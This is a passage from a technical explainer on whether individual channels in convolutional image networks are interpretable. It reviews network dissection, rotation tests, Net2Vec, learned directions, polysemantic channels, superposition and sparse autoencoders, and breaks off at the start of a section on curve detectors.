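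In a second round of rating, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions for these 194 channels and 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Like the claim by Szegedy and colleagues, the count of 194 is based on top images. It includes only channels, so it doesn't show how many random directions would have passed.

### Rotating 256 channels

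The score let researchers compare channels with random directions across a whole dataset. Bau and colleagues' first hypothesis was that most directions in a layer correspond to some concept, in which case replacing the channels with random directions should change which concepts appear but not how many. Their second was that training aligns concepts with the channels, in which case the replacement should reduce the number of concepts.

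They took the 256 channels of conv5 in the network trained on Places205 and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q. Each new channel was a weighted sum of all 256 old ones:

r_j = Σ_i Q_ji · x_i

The squared weights in each sum add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. When Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer only part of the way, the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the rotation grew. They repeated the full rotation ten times each for a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places365, a larger collection of scenes. The number fell in both networks, and fell further in the Places365 network, which had more detectors to begin with.

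If the next layer first multiplies its input by Qᵀ, it undoes the rotation exactly, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The network's outputs therefore stay the same. This works even with ReLUs because the rotation comes after this layer's ReLU and is undone before the next layer's.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether new layers could learn from rotated channels without being given Qᵀ. They froze the convolutional part of the Places365 network and retrained the three layers after it from new random weights, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the ordinary channels and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. Similar accuracy is expected because the retrained part begins with weighted sums of all its inputs, so good accuracy is not evidence that a network's channels are interpretable.

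In their extended paper, Zhou and colleagues report that for one concept, "head", the top images for a random combination of channels looked highly consistent, but the combination had a lower IoU than the best single channel. This helps to explain why the two groups disagreed. Szegedy and colleagues may well have been right about the images they looked at but wrong to generalise from them.

### How far the rotation test reaches

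The 80% drop is in the number of unique detectors, and it may exaggerate the loss for individual channels. Every rotated channel is a mixture of the same 256 channels, so many rotated channels may best match the same few common concepts. This would lower the number of unique detectors more than the number of channels with a label. The choice of cut-off is less of a concern, since Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the counts but leave the ordering of networks stable.

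The test counts only the best label for each channel, so a channel that responds to both horses and dogs counts as a detector for one of them, and its label leaves out the other. The test therefore doesn't show that a channel responds to only one concept. The fixed vocabulary can also make the test miss channels that respond reliably to something Broden has no label for, or give a channel a label that is too specific. For example, the method labeled one AlexNet channel "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines".

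A more basic limitation is that random directions are a weak baseline. Suppose that every concept in a layer of 256 channels lay halfway between two channels, so that no channel was the right axis for any concept. The cosine of the angle between each concept and its two nearest channels would be 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The closest of 256 random directions would typically have a cosine of just under 0.2. The channels would therefore score far better than random directions on the rotation test, even though the sum of two channels would be a better axis for every concept.

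The experiment is thus strong evidence that channels match nameable concepts more closely than random directions do. It can't show that channels are the best directions, and learned combinations of channels match many concepts better than single channels do.

### Same ReLU, different training

The ReLU can't be the whole explanation, since networks with the same non-linearity differ greatly in how many detectors they have. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks. Training on labelled scenes produced the most unique detectors. Networks trained on unlabelled data, for example by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. In a network trained to colour in grey photographs, almost no channels detected colours, presumably because its input never contained any. The ReLU may be why concepts align with single channels,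 but the training task affects which concepts those are.

Adding batch normalisation at every convolutional layer of AlexNet also left it with far fewer unique detectors, although its accuracy was slightly higher than the baseline's (50.5% against about 50.0%). Three more baseline networks, trained from different random initial weights, had about as many unique detectors as the first, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

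Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes by evening out the scales of the channels, but they did not test this. The explanation is incomplete at best, because batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, leaves the correlations between channels in place, and is still followed by a ReLU. Networks with batch normalisation can also have interpretable channels. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use it and had the most unique detectors of the architectures tested, partly because their last layers are wide. VGG had the most relative to its number of channels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also reports many interpretable units in later networks, both supervised and unsupervised.

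### Learned directions as competition

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared the channels with stronger alternatives. They recorded the average activation of each of 256 channels in an early part of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They then used the K-means algorithm to group images with similar activations, and took the centre of each group as a direction.

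Each direction's score was the visual similarity among the five images with the strongest responses, as measured by another trained network. In early layers, this measure agreed fairly well with people's choices in an earlier experiment, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The K-means directions scored higher than the channels, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them.

This method has a built-in advantage on such a test because it looks for groups of images with similar activations, and the images that most strongly activate a direction through the centre of a group are likely to be similar. Klindt and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, in which a program had to pick which of two new images belonged with a direction's top images. They made this test harder by using images with less extreme responses. The learned directions still did better, with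 the largest gain when the program compared colours and the smallest when it compared class labels.

Untrained networks also showed a gap between channels and learned directions, so some of the learned directions' advantage must come from the images and the architecture rather than from features that training has spread over several channels.

Klindt and colleagues also added channels together in pairs. Most sums scored lower than the better of their two channels, which we would expect even without a privileged basis. If all three directions were equally good on average and their scores were unrelated, the sum would score highest only one time in three. The more useful finding is that the channels with the highest scores gained least from being added to another channel, which suggests that some channels are already good axes while others are not.

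The same analysis favoured learned directions in recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques shown 1,379 images. The advantage was at least as large as in the network. Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage in human brain scans, but each unit in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the scans are a poor test of single neurons.

### Axes that separate networks share

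One can also test for special axes without naming any concepts, by comparing the channels of two separately trained networks. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, the networks might represent images in the same way but in differently rotated coordinates, and their channels would match no better than chance. Many standard measures of similarity between networks are unaffected by rotations, so they can't detect whether individual channels match.

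Suppose one network gives (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a car, and a second gives (0, 1) for a dog and (1, 0) for a car. Swapping the second network's channels makes its outputs identical to the first's. A third network gives (0.71, 0.71) for a dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for a car. The distance between dog and car is the same in all three networks. Rotating the third network's outputs by 45 degrees would make them match the first's, but reordering its channels would not, because each of them mixes the first network's two channels.

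Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure of this kind that also works for layers of different sizes. For layers of equal size, it finds the one-to-one pairing of channels whose responses differ least in total:

d(X, Y) = min over P of ‖X − Y P‖

Here X and Y hold the two networks' responses, with a row for each image and a column for each channel, and P can only reorder columns. When the layers have different numbers of channels, a channel can be matched to several partners, but all channels in a layer must have the same total weight. Without this rule, a very wide layer would seem similar to almost anything, because every channel could be matched to its most similar partner. Khosla and Williams report that the responses of individual units match above chance in biological networks and even in deep layers of artificial ones.

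Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison and found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes. The result is still a useful complement to network dissection because it doesn't depend on a vocabulary of concepts. But shared axes aren't necessarily interpretable. If two networks each had a channel that responded to both dogs and cars, the channels would match perfectly even though neither represented a single concept.

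Neuroscientists disagree about how common selective neurons are. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a preprint that found non-selective neurons in much of the mouse cortex. Some researchers argue that older studies, which typically used a single electrode, missed quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Picking the neatest channels for an article about a network creates a similar bias. Network dissection and soft matching avoid this bias by including every channel in a layer.

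Shared axes may also improve a network's accuracy. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks of two architectures on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to classify images while making the channels of one layer either as similar as possible to those of a reference network or as different as possible. At every layer, the networks with similar channels were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

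Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that privileged axes improve performance when a network has non-linearities such as ReLUs. However, their similarity measure reflects both the individual channels and the overall arrangement of the images, so pushing a network away from a well-trained reference may deprive it of useful information as well as useful axes. A cleaner control would train the second group to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information along different axes.

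## Concepts that need several channels

Comparing a single channel with a direction fitted to the concept in its label is a harder test than the rotation test. If the fitted direction detects many instances that the channel misses, the channel captures the concept only partially, even if it does far better than random directions.

Fong and Vedaldi made this comparison for more than a thousand concepts. Their method, Net2Vec, learns one weight per channel for each concept. They mostly tested AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using Broden, the labelled image dataset from network dissection.

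### Fitting weights to a concept

Their segmentation task covers the 682 concepts that people have outlined in the images. As in network dissection, Net2Vec first reduces each channel's map to ones at its strongest 0.5% of positions and zeros elsewhere. The combination then adds up these maps:

s = Σ_k w_k · m_k

Here m_k is the reduced map of channel k and w_k is its learned weight. The combination marks every position where s is positive. In the first section's invented code, for example, the weights 1, 1 and −1 picked out dogs.

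Fong and Vedaldi used one set of images to choose the best single channel and train the weights, then computed the IoU of both on another set. They scored each concept only on images that contain it, so false alarms in other images don't lower the score. The test therefore measures completeness more than exclusivity.

The classification task is to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, and it covers 1,189 concepts. The full classifier averages each channel over all positions and adds up the averages with learned weights and a bias. Guessing would be right half the time. The single-channel classifier uses only the channel with the largest absolute weight in the full classifier, with a new weight and bias fitted to it alone. This may not be the best single channel, since a channel that only removes noise can also have a large weight, so the comparison may slightly understate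 how well single channels can do.

### What the combination adds

The table shows, for each of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single channel.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

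These percentages are less impressive than they look because a combination can put all its weight on one channel. A perfectly fitted combination would therefore never do worse than a single channel on the training images, and the table counts ties in the combination's favour.

The size of the improvement is better evidence. Combinations did better on average in both tasks, starting in the first layer, and up to four times as well for some colours. The 0.5% cut-off, which caps a single channel's score for large concepts, may explain part of the improvement. Adding channels enlarges the area a combination can mark, whether or not the network spreads "blue" over many channels.

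In segmentation at conv5, the combination did worse than a single channel for about a quarter of the concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that these concepts either had few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, or were tiny objects that covered less than 1% of the image on average. The weights overfit when there are few examples, and training is unstable for tiny objects, especially in later layers, whose maps are coarse. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures at conv5 had at most 20 training images that contained the concept. Fitting 256 weights to so few positive examples will probably overfit, so these failures are poor evidence that a single channel was enough.

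Combinations of channels also did better than single channels in VGG16, GoogLeNet, and five versions of AlexNet trained without human labels. They improved the scores by a factor of 2 to 4 in the networks trained with labels and 5 to 6 in those trained without. Fong and Vedaldi take the larger improvement as a sign that the networks trained without labels spread the Broden concepts over more channels.

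### How many channels a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many of conv5's 256 channels a concept needs by keeping only the channels with the largest weights and fitting new weights to them. In segmentation, average performance peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, scenes needed about 15 channels, and performance for most other categories levelled off by 50.

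These numbers depend on the method as well as the network. Beyond 8 channels, the segmentation scores for parts and materials fell, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training with more weights. With a better training method, a ninth channel might have helped. The high number for colours may again be related to the cut-off, since 8 channels that each mark 0.5% of the positions can mark at most 4% in total.

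*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) gives an example of such a combination: the neurons that a regression model relies on most to predict a volleyball concept found in a ResNet-50. One neuron responds to the edges of a volleyball net against the background and to balls high in the air, but also to other grid-like textures. Another responds to athletes in indoor gyms, especially their lower bodies, and a third to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in the picture. None of them is a volleyball detector, and their individual mistakes help explain why the regression model predicts the concept in some images where it doesn't belong.

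Channels can also be trained to share a concept. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent et al., 2021) divided each layer's channels into groups and added a training reward for channels in the same group being active in the same parts of an image. In a small network trained to find squares among coloured shapes, this raised the number of shape and colour concepts with a matching channel from 10 of 15 to 14.

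### Channels that do well alone

One Net2Vec result favours single channels. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared each channel's weight in the combination, counting negative weights as zero, with how well the channel did alone. The two were significantly correlated for 82% of the 682 concepts at conv5 and 47% at conv1. So the best single channels usually include some of the important members of the combination.

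However, a correlation can be significant here and still be weak. With 256 channels, a correlation of about 0.16 passes the test (p < 0.01) but accounts for under 3% of the variation in the weights. In the version of AlexNet tested, conv1 has only 64 channels, so the correlation there must reach about 0.32. Part of the rise from 47% to 82% may therefore reflect the wider layer. The test also leaves out channels with negative weights, such as channel 3 in the invented code, which is useless alone but needed to exclude cars and cats.

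### Random, single and learned directions

Net2Vec is consistent with the rotation test because the two compare channels with different alternatives. The best single channel can match a concept better than a random direction does, as in the rotation test, but less well than a direction fitted to that concept, as in Net2Vec.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, found both effects in one layer. They compared the channels in the last convolutional layer of several networks with the layer's principal components and with directions learned by their method. The method sorts image patches into overlapping groups without labels and tries to keep each patch in as few groups as possible. For each group, it learns a direction that separates its patches from the rest. They then labelled every direction by network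 dissection.

In a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the 512 channels matched 204 different concepts, while the 512 principal components matched only 63, a drop of 69%. A full set of principal components is a rotation of the channels (after subtracting their averages), so this comparison nearly repeats the rotation test. The 512 learned directions matched 264 or 269 concepts, depending on the variant of the method. Slightly fewer directions than channels received a label (407 versus 414), so the gain came from fewer directions sharing the same label.

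The table gives averages for the variant tuned for interpretability, which learns as many directions as the layer has channels. Precision, the share of marked patches that contain the concept, measures exclusivity. Recall, the share of patches containing the concept that are marked, measures completeness.

| Network | Precision, channels | Precision, learned directions | Recall, channels | Recall, learned directions |
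|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

In four of the five networks, the learned directions are much more exclusive than the channels. They are hardly more complete, and even in Inception-v3 they miss about 70% of the patches on average. This may be partly because Broden's labels are broad. For example, a direction that finds only skyscrapers would have low recall if its label were "building". Net2Vec did better on completeness because it fitted each combination to a label, but this method works only for concepts someone has already thought of and outlined.

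In these results, combinations of channels keep their advantage over single channels in convolutional networks as recent as EfficientNet (2019), although the advantage is small in VGG16. The counts of 8, 16 and 128 channels come from one layer of AlexNet and may not apply to other networks.

### What people recognise

Network dissection can only test for concepts on its list. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) relied on human judgements instead. They recruited 481 participants for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or a learned direction, and nine contrasting images that didn't. The participant then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

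Colin and colleagues studied 80 channels from each of two networks, spread over many layers. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activations on those images. This gave ten directions, from which they chose the one that was strongest on the most images.

| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with channels | Correct with learned directions |
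|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any with a weak response | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Weak response, similar objects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Weak response, similar objects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second row comes from an experiment that addresses a flaw in the first. If the contrasting images are all monkeys, a participant can reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the channel responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images with the same or related object labels, and the advantage of the learned directions nearly doubled. They say the control worked only partially.

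The channels did quite well, with more than three out of four answers correct. The learned directions' advantage grew in deeper layers, where people most often look for channels that represent objects. But the experiments used only images with strong responses, so they don't test completeness. The factorisation also finds patterns that recur across images, which probably helps it on a test of whether images belong together. The K-means directions of Klindt and colleagues probably had the same advantage.

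The choice between channels and directions also affected which network seemed more interpretable. With channels, the two networks came out about equal. With learned directions, ResNet50 was ahead. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more channels, so that testing them one by one underestimates it. To check this, they computed for each learned direction d in a layer with p channels

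(√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

In the inner fraction, the numerator is the sum of the weights' absolute values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 for a single channel and 0 for equal weights on all channels. It averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 channels, equal weights on 100 channels would give 0.40, and on about 86 would give 0.45. Real weights are uneven, so a few large ones may account for most of the effect, as they seem to in Net2Vec, but these directions are far from single channels in both networks.

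The evidence on learned directions is less clear for newer architectures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, a popular way of learning directions, on three vision transformers, which are image networks that mainly use attention layers instead of convolutions. A language model described what a direction responds to, then used that description to predict the direction's activations on other images. The accuracy of these predictions was not correlated with the usual measures of interpretability, and those measures were not correlated with one another. A direction that does well on one measure may therefore still mean little to people.

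### Present in a layer or used by the network

A fitted combination of channels shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi trained weights for segmentation and for classification, and the two tasks gave different directions for the same concept. At conv5, the segmentation weights for "dog" are most similar to those for "cat" (with a cosine of 0.81) and "horse", while the classification weights for "dog" are most similar to those for "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw". Finding a muzzle is enough to tell that an image contains a dog, but outlining the dog takes more. Each direction works well for the task it was trained on, but the next layer may use neither.

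A channel that responds strongly to an image doesn't necessarily contribute much to the network's prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the images that activate a channel most aren't always those in which it matters most to the prediction.

Testing for use means changing the activations, and the best direction for reading a concept may be the wrong one to change. Suppose a patch contains an amount a of dog and an amount b of grass, and the network stores them as follows:

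channel 1 = a

channel 2 = a + b

Channel 1 then responds to every dog and to nothing else, so the reading direction is (1, 0). But adding more dog to the patch raises both channels equally, so the writing direction is (1, 1). Setting channel 1 to zero leaves the dog's contribution to channel 2 in place, and a later layer may still respond to it. A concept can therefore be read from one channel even though the network stores it in two.

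Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions for each concept, which they call the decoding (reading) and encoding (writing) directions. They estimate the writing direction with the covariance formula of Haufe and colleagues, but only from patches that contain the concept. Using all patches would distort the estimate because a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, which makes the two concepts negatively correlated. To check the estimates, they changed the pixels of images to strengthen the response of a concept's detector and recorded how the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine above 0.7 with the direction in which the activations moved.

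Doumanoglou and colleagues then moved activations along the directions and measured how consistently this raised or lowered the probability of each class, on a scale from 0 (no consistent effect) to 1. In ResNet18, the principal components were the least interpretable directions but had the most consistent effect, averaging 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the channels and 0.61 to 0.63 for the learned directions. VGG16 was the exception, as its learned directions scored higher than its channels, at 0.90 to 0.91 compared with 0.87. In the other three networks, channels and learned directions were within 0.02 of each other. The researchers suspect that directions that mix several concepts have higher averages because they affect many classes, while purer ones affect only a few.

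## Channels that respond to several concepts

Nearly every channel responds to more than one concept if the list of concepts is long enough. A channel that responds to wheels, for example, will also respond to cars, buses and bicycles, but it still has one clear meaning. A *polysemantic* channel responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so no single label describes it well.

### One shared feature or two unrelated ones

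Channel 66 in AlexNet's conv5 layer responds to sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that it responds to the animals' torsos in the images where it matches these labels best. The channel may well be exclusive to "torso of a farm animal", even though it isn't exclusive to any of the three labels. They add that people may or may not be able to interpret the feature behind such a group of concepts.

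The number of concepts that fit a channel doesn't show whether those concepts share a feature. In conv1, about 15% of the channels were the best single channel for at least 20 of the 682 outlined concepts. But conv1 has only 64 channels, so each must be the best one for 10.7 concepts on average, even if every channel detects exactly one kind of edge or colour.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, found similar channels in another ResNet-50, including one that responds to printed letters and orcas, and one that responds to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog.

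A channel that responds to two seemingly unrelated things isn't necessarily polysemantic, because the two may share a property. Channel 271 in the network of Dreyer and colleagues responds to toy windmills and dog ears, which both contain triangles. Someone might similarly argue that orcas and printed letters share a sharp contrast between black and white. But with enough imagination one can find a common property for almost any two things, so it helps to examine how the network computes the response as well as which pictures produce it.

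### Three features in two channels

The best-known explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has channels. Suppose a layer has two channels, c1 and c2, and stores features for three objects. A cat gives (1, 0), a car gives (0, 1) and a clock gives (0.7, 0.7). If two objects appear together, their values add up. Both channels are polysemantic, since c1 responds to cats and clocks and c2 to cars and clocks. The next layer can still tell the objects apart with three simple readouts, one per object.

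| At this position | c1 | c2 | Cat: ReLU(c1 − c2) | Car: ReLU(c2 − c1) | Clock: ReLU(c1 + c2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The clock reader needs its ReLU. Without it, outputting 0 for an empty position requires a bias of 0. Outputting 0 for a cat then requires a weight of 0 on c1, and outputting 0 for a car requires a weight of 0 on c2. With these values, the reader also outputs 0 for a clock.

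The readers fail when a cat and a car appear together. They detect neither, and instead detect a clock at strength 1, two and a half times the strength of their response to a real clock. This matters less when objects are rare. If each object appears at 1% of positions, independently of the others, a cat and a car coincide at about one position in 10,000, while a clock appears at one in 100, so only about 1% of clock detections are false. If each object appeared at 30% of positions, about 17% of clock detections would be false.

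Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out when sharing is worthwhile in an even smaller case. Two features share one number h, to which the first adds 1 and the second adds −1. The readers ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are wrong only if both features are present, because h is then 0. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is p² per feature, or 2p² in total. The alternative is to reserve h for one feature and always report the other as absent, which has an expected error of p. Sharing is better if

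2p² < p, or p < ½

With p = 0.01, sharing the channel gives an error of 0.0002 and reserving it gives 0.01. A channel can't be negative after a ReLU, so this models the trade-off rather than a real channel.

How well two features can share a channel depends mostly on how often they occur together. Features that exclude each other can share channels with little interference, even if both are common. Hesse and colleagues note that a beak and a car mirror rarely appear in the same photograph, and the same is presumably true of digital clocks and cauliflowers.

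### Other causes of polysemantic channels

A channel can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough channels for all its features. Suppose the layer described above stored only cats and clocks, still as (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7). Channel c1 would respond to both, because the features don't line up with the channels. But the next layer could recover the clock as c2/0.7 and the cat as c1 − c2 without error, even when both are present. Shi and colleagues give a cleaner example, in which two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the channel axes. The ReLU makes such arrangements less likely but doesn't rule them out.

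Another cause is chance, since a channel's random starting weights may make it slightly useful for two features. Shi and colleagues describe small models with at least as many channels as features in which training then strengthens the channel's response to both. Noise or a penalty that favours few active channels can preserve this overlap, even though each feature could have had its own channel. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add that noise during training may lead a network to store features redundantly over several channels.

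Any of these causes can produce a channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, so we can't identify the cause from the channel's responses alone. To establish superposition, we would have to show that we can recover more features from the layer than it has channels. Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

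The slices of a polysemantic channel's filter provide a way to separate its concepts. A channel that detects animal torsos should respond to sheep and cows through much the same channels in the previous layer, whereas a channel that detects two unrelated things should respond to each through different input channels. Hesse and colleagues used this idea to develop a test for polysemantic channels and a way to repair them.

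The first step is to find channels that matter to more than one ImageNet class. A channel's relevance to a class score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, summed over all positions. The channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total relevance in over 75% of the class's training images. The layer has 2,048 channels, so the average share is about 0.05% and only very influential channels qualify. Channels that qualify for two or more classes are candidates.

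Next, for each class, they calculate how relevant every channel in the previous layer is to the candidate channel, again as activation times gradient, and average over the class's images. This gives one list of numbers per class, the *average relevance vector*. For a plain convolution, each number is one slice's average contribution to the filter's sum.

They then calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists and classify the channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. The similarity is 0.47 for digital clocks and cauliflowers in channel 1660.

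An invented channel with three inputs shows how the repair works:

| Input channel | Relevance for clocks | Relevance for cauliflowers | Clock copy | Cauliflower copy | Residual copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| B | 0 | 4 | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| C | 2 | 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The cosine of the two lists is (4×0 + 0×4 + 2×2) / (√20 × √20) = 0.2, so the channel is polysemantic by this definition. The method inserts a new layer in front of the original one, with three copies of the channel's filter. The clock copy drops the slices that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy drops those that matter mainly for clocks. Slices that matter about equally for both remain in both copies, so simply adding the copies would count them twice. The residual copy contains only these slices and enters with a weight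 of −1:

(A + C) + (B + C) − C = A + B + C

The letters now stand for each slice's contribution. The split only regroups the terms of the original sum, so the network's predictions stay the same for any input, but the regrouping has to happen before a ReLU.

The clock copy drops a slice if the slice's relevance for cauliflowers, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, is still larger than its relevance for clocks. The method automatically picks the factor that best separates the two copies' activations on the training images.

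Hesse and colleagues then measured each copy's activation on validation images, as a percentage of the original channel's activation. The table gives averages over all the channels in the layer that their test classed as polysemantic.

| Images | First copy | Second copy | Residual copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

On each class, one copy contributes slightly more than the original channel, and the other contributes a slightly negative amount. The inputs that detect one concept seem to slightly suppress the channel when the other concept is present. The two copies' percentages add up to about 105% for one class and 104% for the other, slightly more than the 100% that an exact split should give.

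These images are new, whereas a good score on the training images would mean little because the copies were fitted to them. The test leaves out photographs in which the original channel contributed 3% of the relevance or less, which excludes up to a quarter of the photographs. For channel 1660, pictures optimised to excite each copy show mostly clock parts or mostly cauliflower. Some cauliflower texture is still visible in the clock picture, perhaps because the copies share many slices.

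This is good evidence that the two classes activate the channel in different ways, but slightly weaker evidence that the channel has two unrelated meanings. A channel for vehicles might detect cars by their wheels and boats by their sails, and its relevance vectors would then differ even though "vehicle" is a good label. To help check for such cases, the supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* compares each cosine with the distance between the two class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all the pairs with a cosine below 0.5 are far apart in meaning.

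The researchers also used that check to guide their choice of the 0.5 cutoff, and they picked the other thresholds by hand. Channel 1660, the showcase example, passes only narrowly and wouldn't count as polysemantic with a cutoff of 0.45.

The method also depends on class labels, so it can't find two concepts that occur within one class, or a concept such as grass that appears in the background of many classes. It splits a channel into two concepts at a time, although Hesse and colleagues expect that one could apply it repeatedly. They describe the work as a proof of concept and tested only the last convolutional layer, where channels are most likely to correspond to classes. In an early layer, a channel that responds to two textures might not be relevant to any particular class.

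### Grouping images without class labels

PURE, the earlier method, uses the same kind of relevance but needs no class labels. Dreyer and colleagues take the 100 images that activate a channel most strongly and calculate a relevance vector for each. K-means clustering splits these vectors into two groups. Each group represents a "virtual" channel, and a new image belongs to the virtual channel whose average vector is closest to the image's own vector.

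They compared this with grouping the images by the activations of the channel's own layer, which describe everything in the photograph. For instance, one channel responds to vegetation on the horizon, and two of its images have very different activations if one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. The relevance vectors leave out most of this other content because they include only what excited the channel.

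Dreyer and colleagues scored the groups by cropping each image to the part that mattered for the channel and using CLIP, a separate network that places similar images close together, to compare the crops. Grouping by relevance gave more coherent groups than grouping by activation in all three ResNets they tested, for every number of groups from two to five. Grouping by relevance did almost as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, another large image network, which they treated as an ideal.

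The windmill channel shows a weakness of this score. Splitting channel 271 would improve the score, because CLIP puts dogs and windmills far apart. But it would also split what seems to be one feature of the network, since the relevance vectors of the channel's dogs and windmills suggest that they belong together. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate things that look different to us or things that are different for the network. For judging exclusivity, the second aim is better, because otherwise every abstract feature would count as polysemantic.

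K-means returns two groups even for a channel with one meaning, so it is also necessary to measure how far apart the groups are. A few hundred of the 2,048 channels in the ResNet-50's penultimate layer stand out as polysemantic by the CLIP measure. Three of five randomly picked channels looked polysemantic, one of them with three meanings, but five channels are too few to estimate the share that are polysemantic. Both results concern only the strongest responses.

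PURE can find a split that doesn't follow class boundaries, and it leaves the network unchanged. Its virtual channels are therefore not part of the network, and Hesse and colleagues point out that standard tools such as feature visualisation are hard or impossible to apply to them. The copies made by Hesse and colleagues' method are real channels, so these tools work on them directly.

### Sparse autoencoders

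Splitting one channel at a time doesn't help with a feature that is spread over many channels. *Sparse autoencoders* look for the features of a whole layer at once. Let x be the list of channel values at one position. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

Each d_i is a direction in the layer, f_i is the strength of feature i at this position, and b is a constant. There are usually several times as many directions as channels. The autoencoder calculates the strengths with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ · Σ_i f_i, which keeps most strengths at zero. λ sets how strict the penalty is.

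In the example with two channels, the penalty affects which description an autoencoder chooses. An autoencoder with the right three directions could describe the clock's values, (0.7, 0.7), as 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a car, with strengths that total 1.4, or as one clock, with a total of 1. The penalty is lower for the clock, which is correct. When a cat and a car appear together, the values are (1, 1). The correct description has a total of 2, but a clock of strength 1.43 reproduces the values equally well, so the penalty is lower for the wrong description. Autoencoders therefore rely on these concepts rarely appearing together as much as the network does.

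### Curve detectors missing from the channels

Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The network's curve channels were a good test because researchers had already reconstructed their circuit by hand. These channels cover many orientations, but with gaps.

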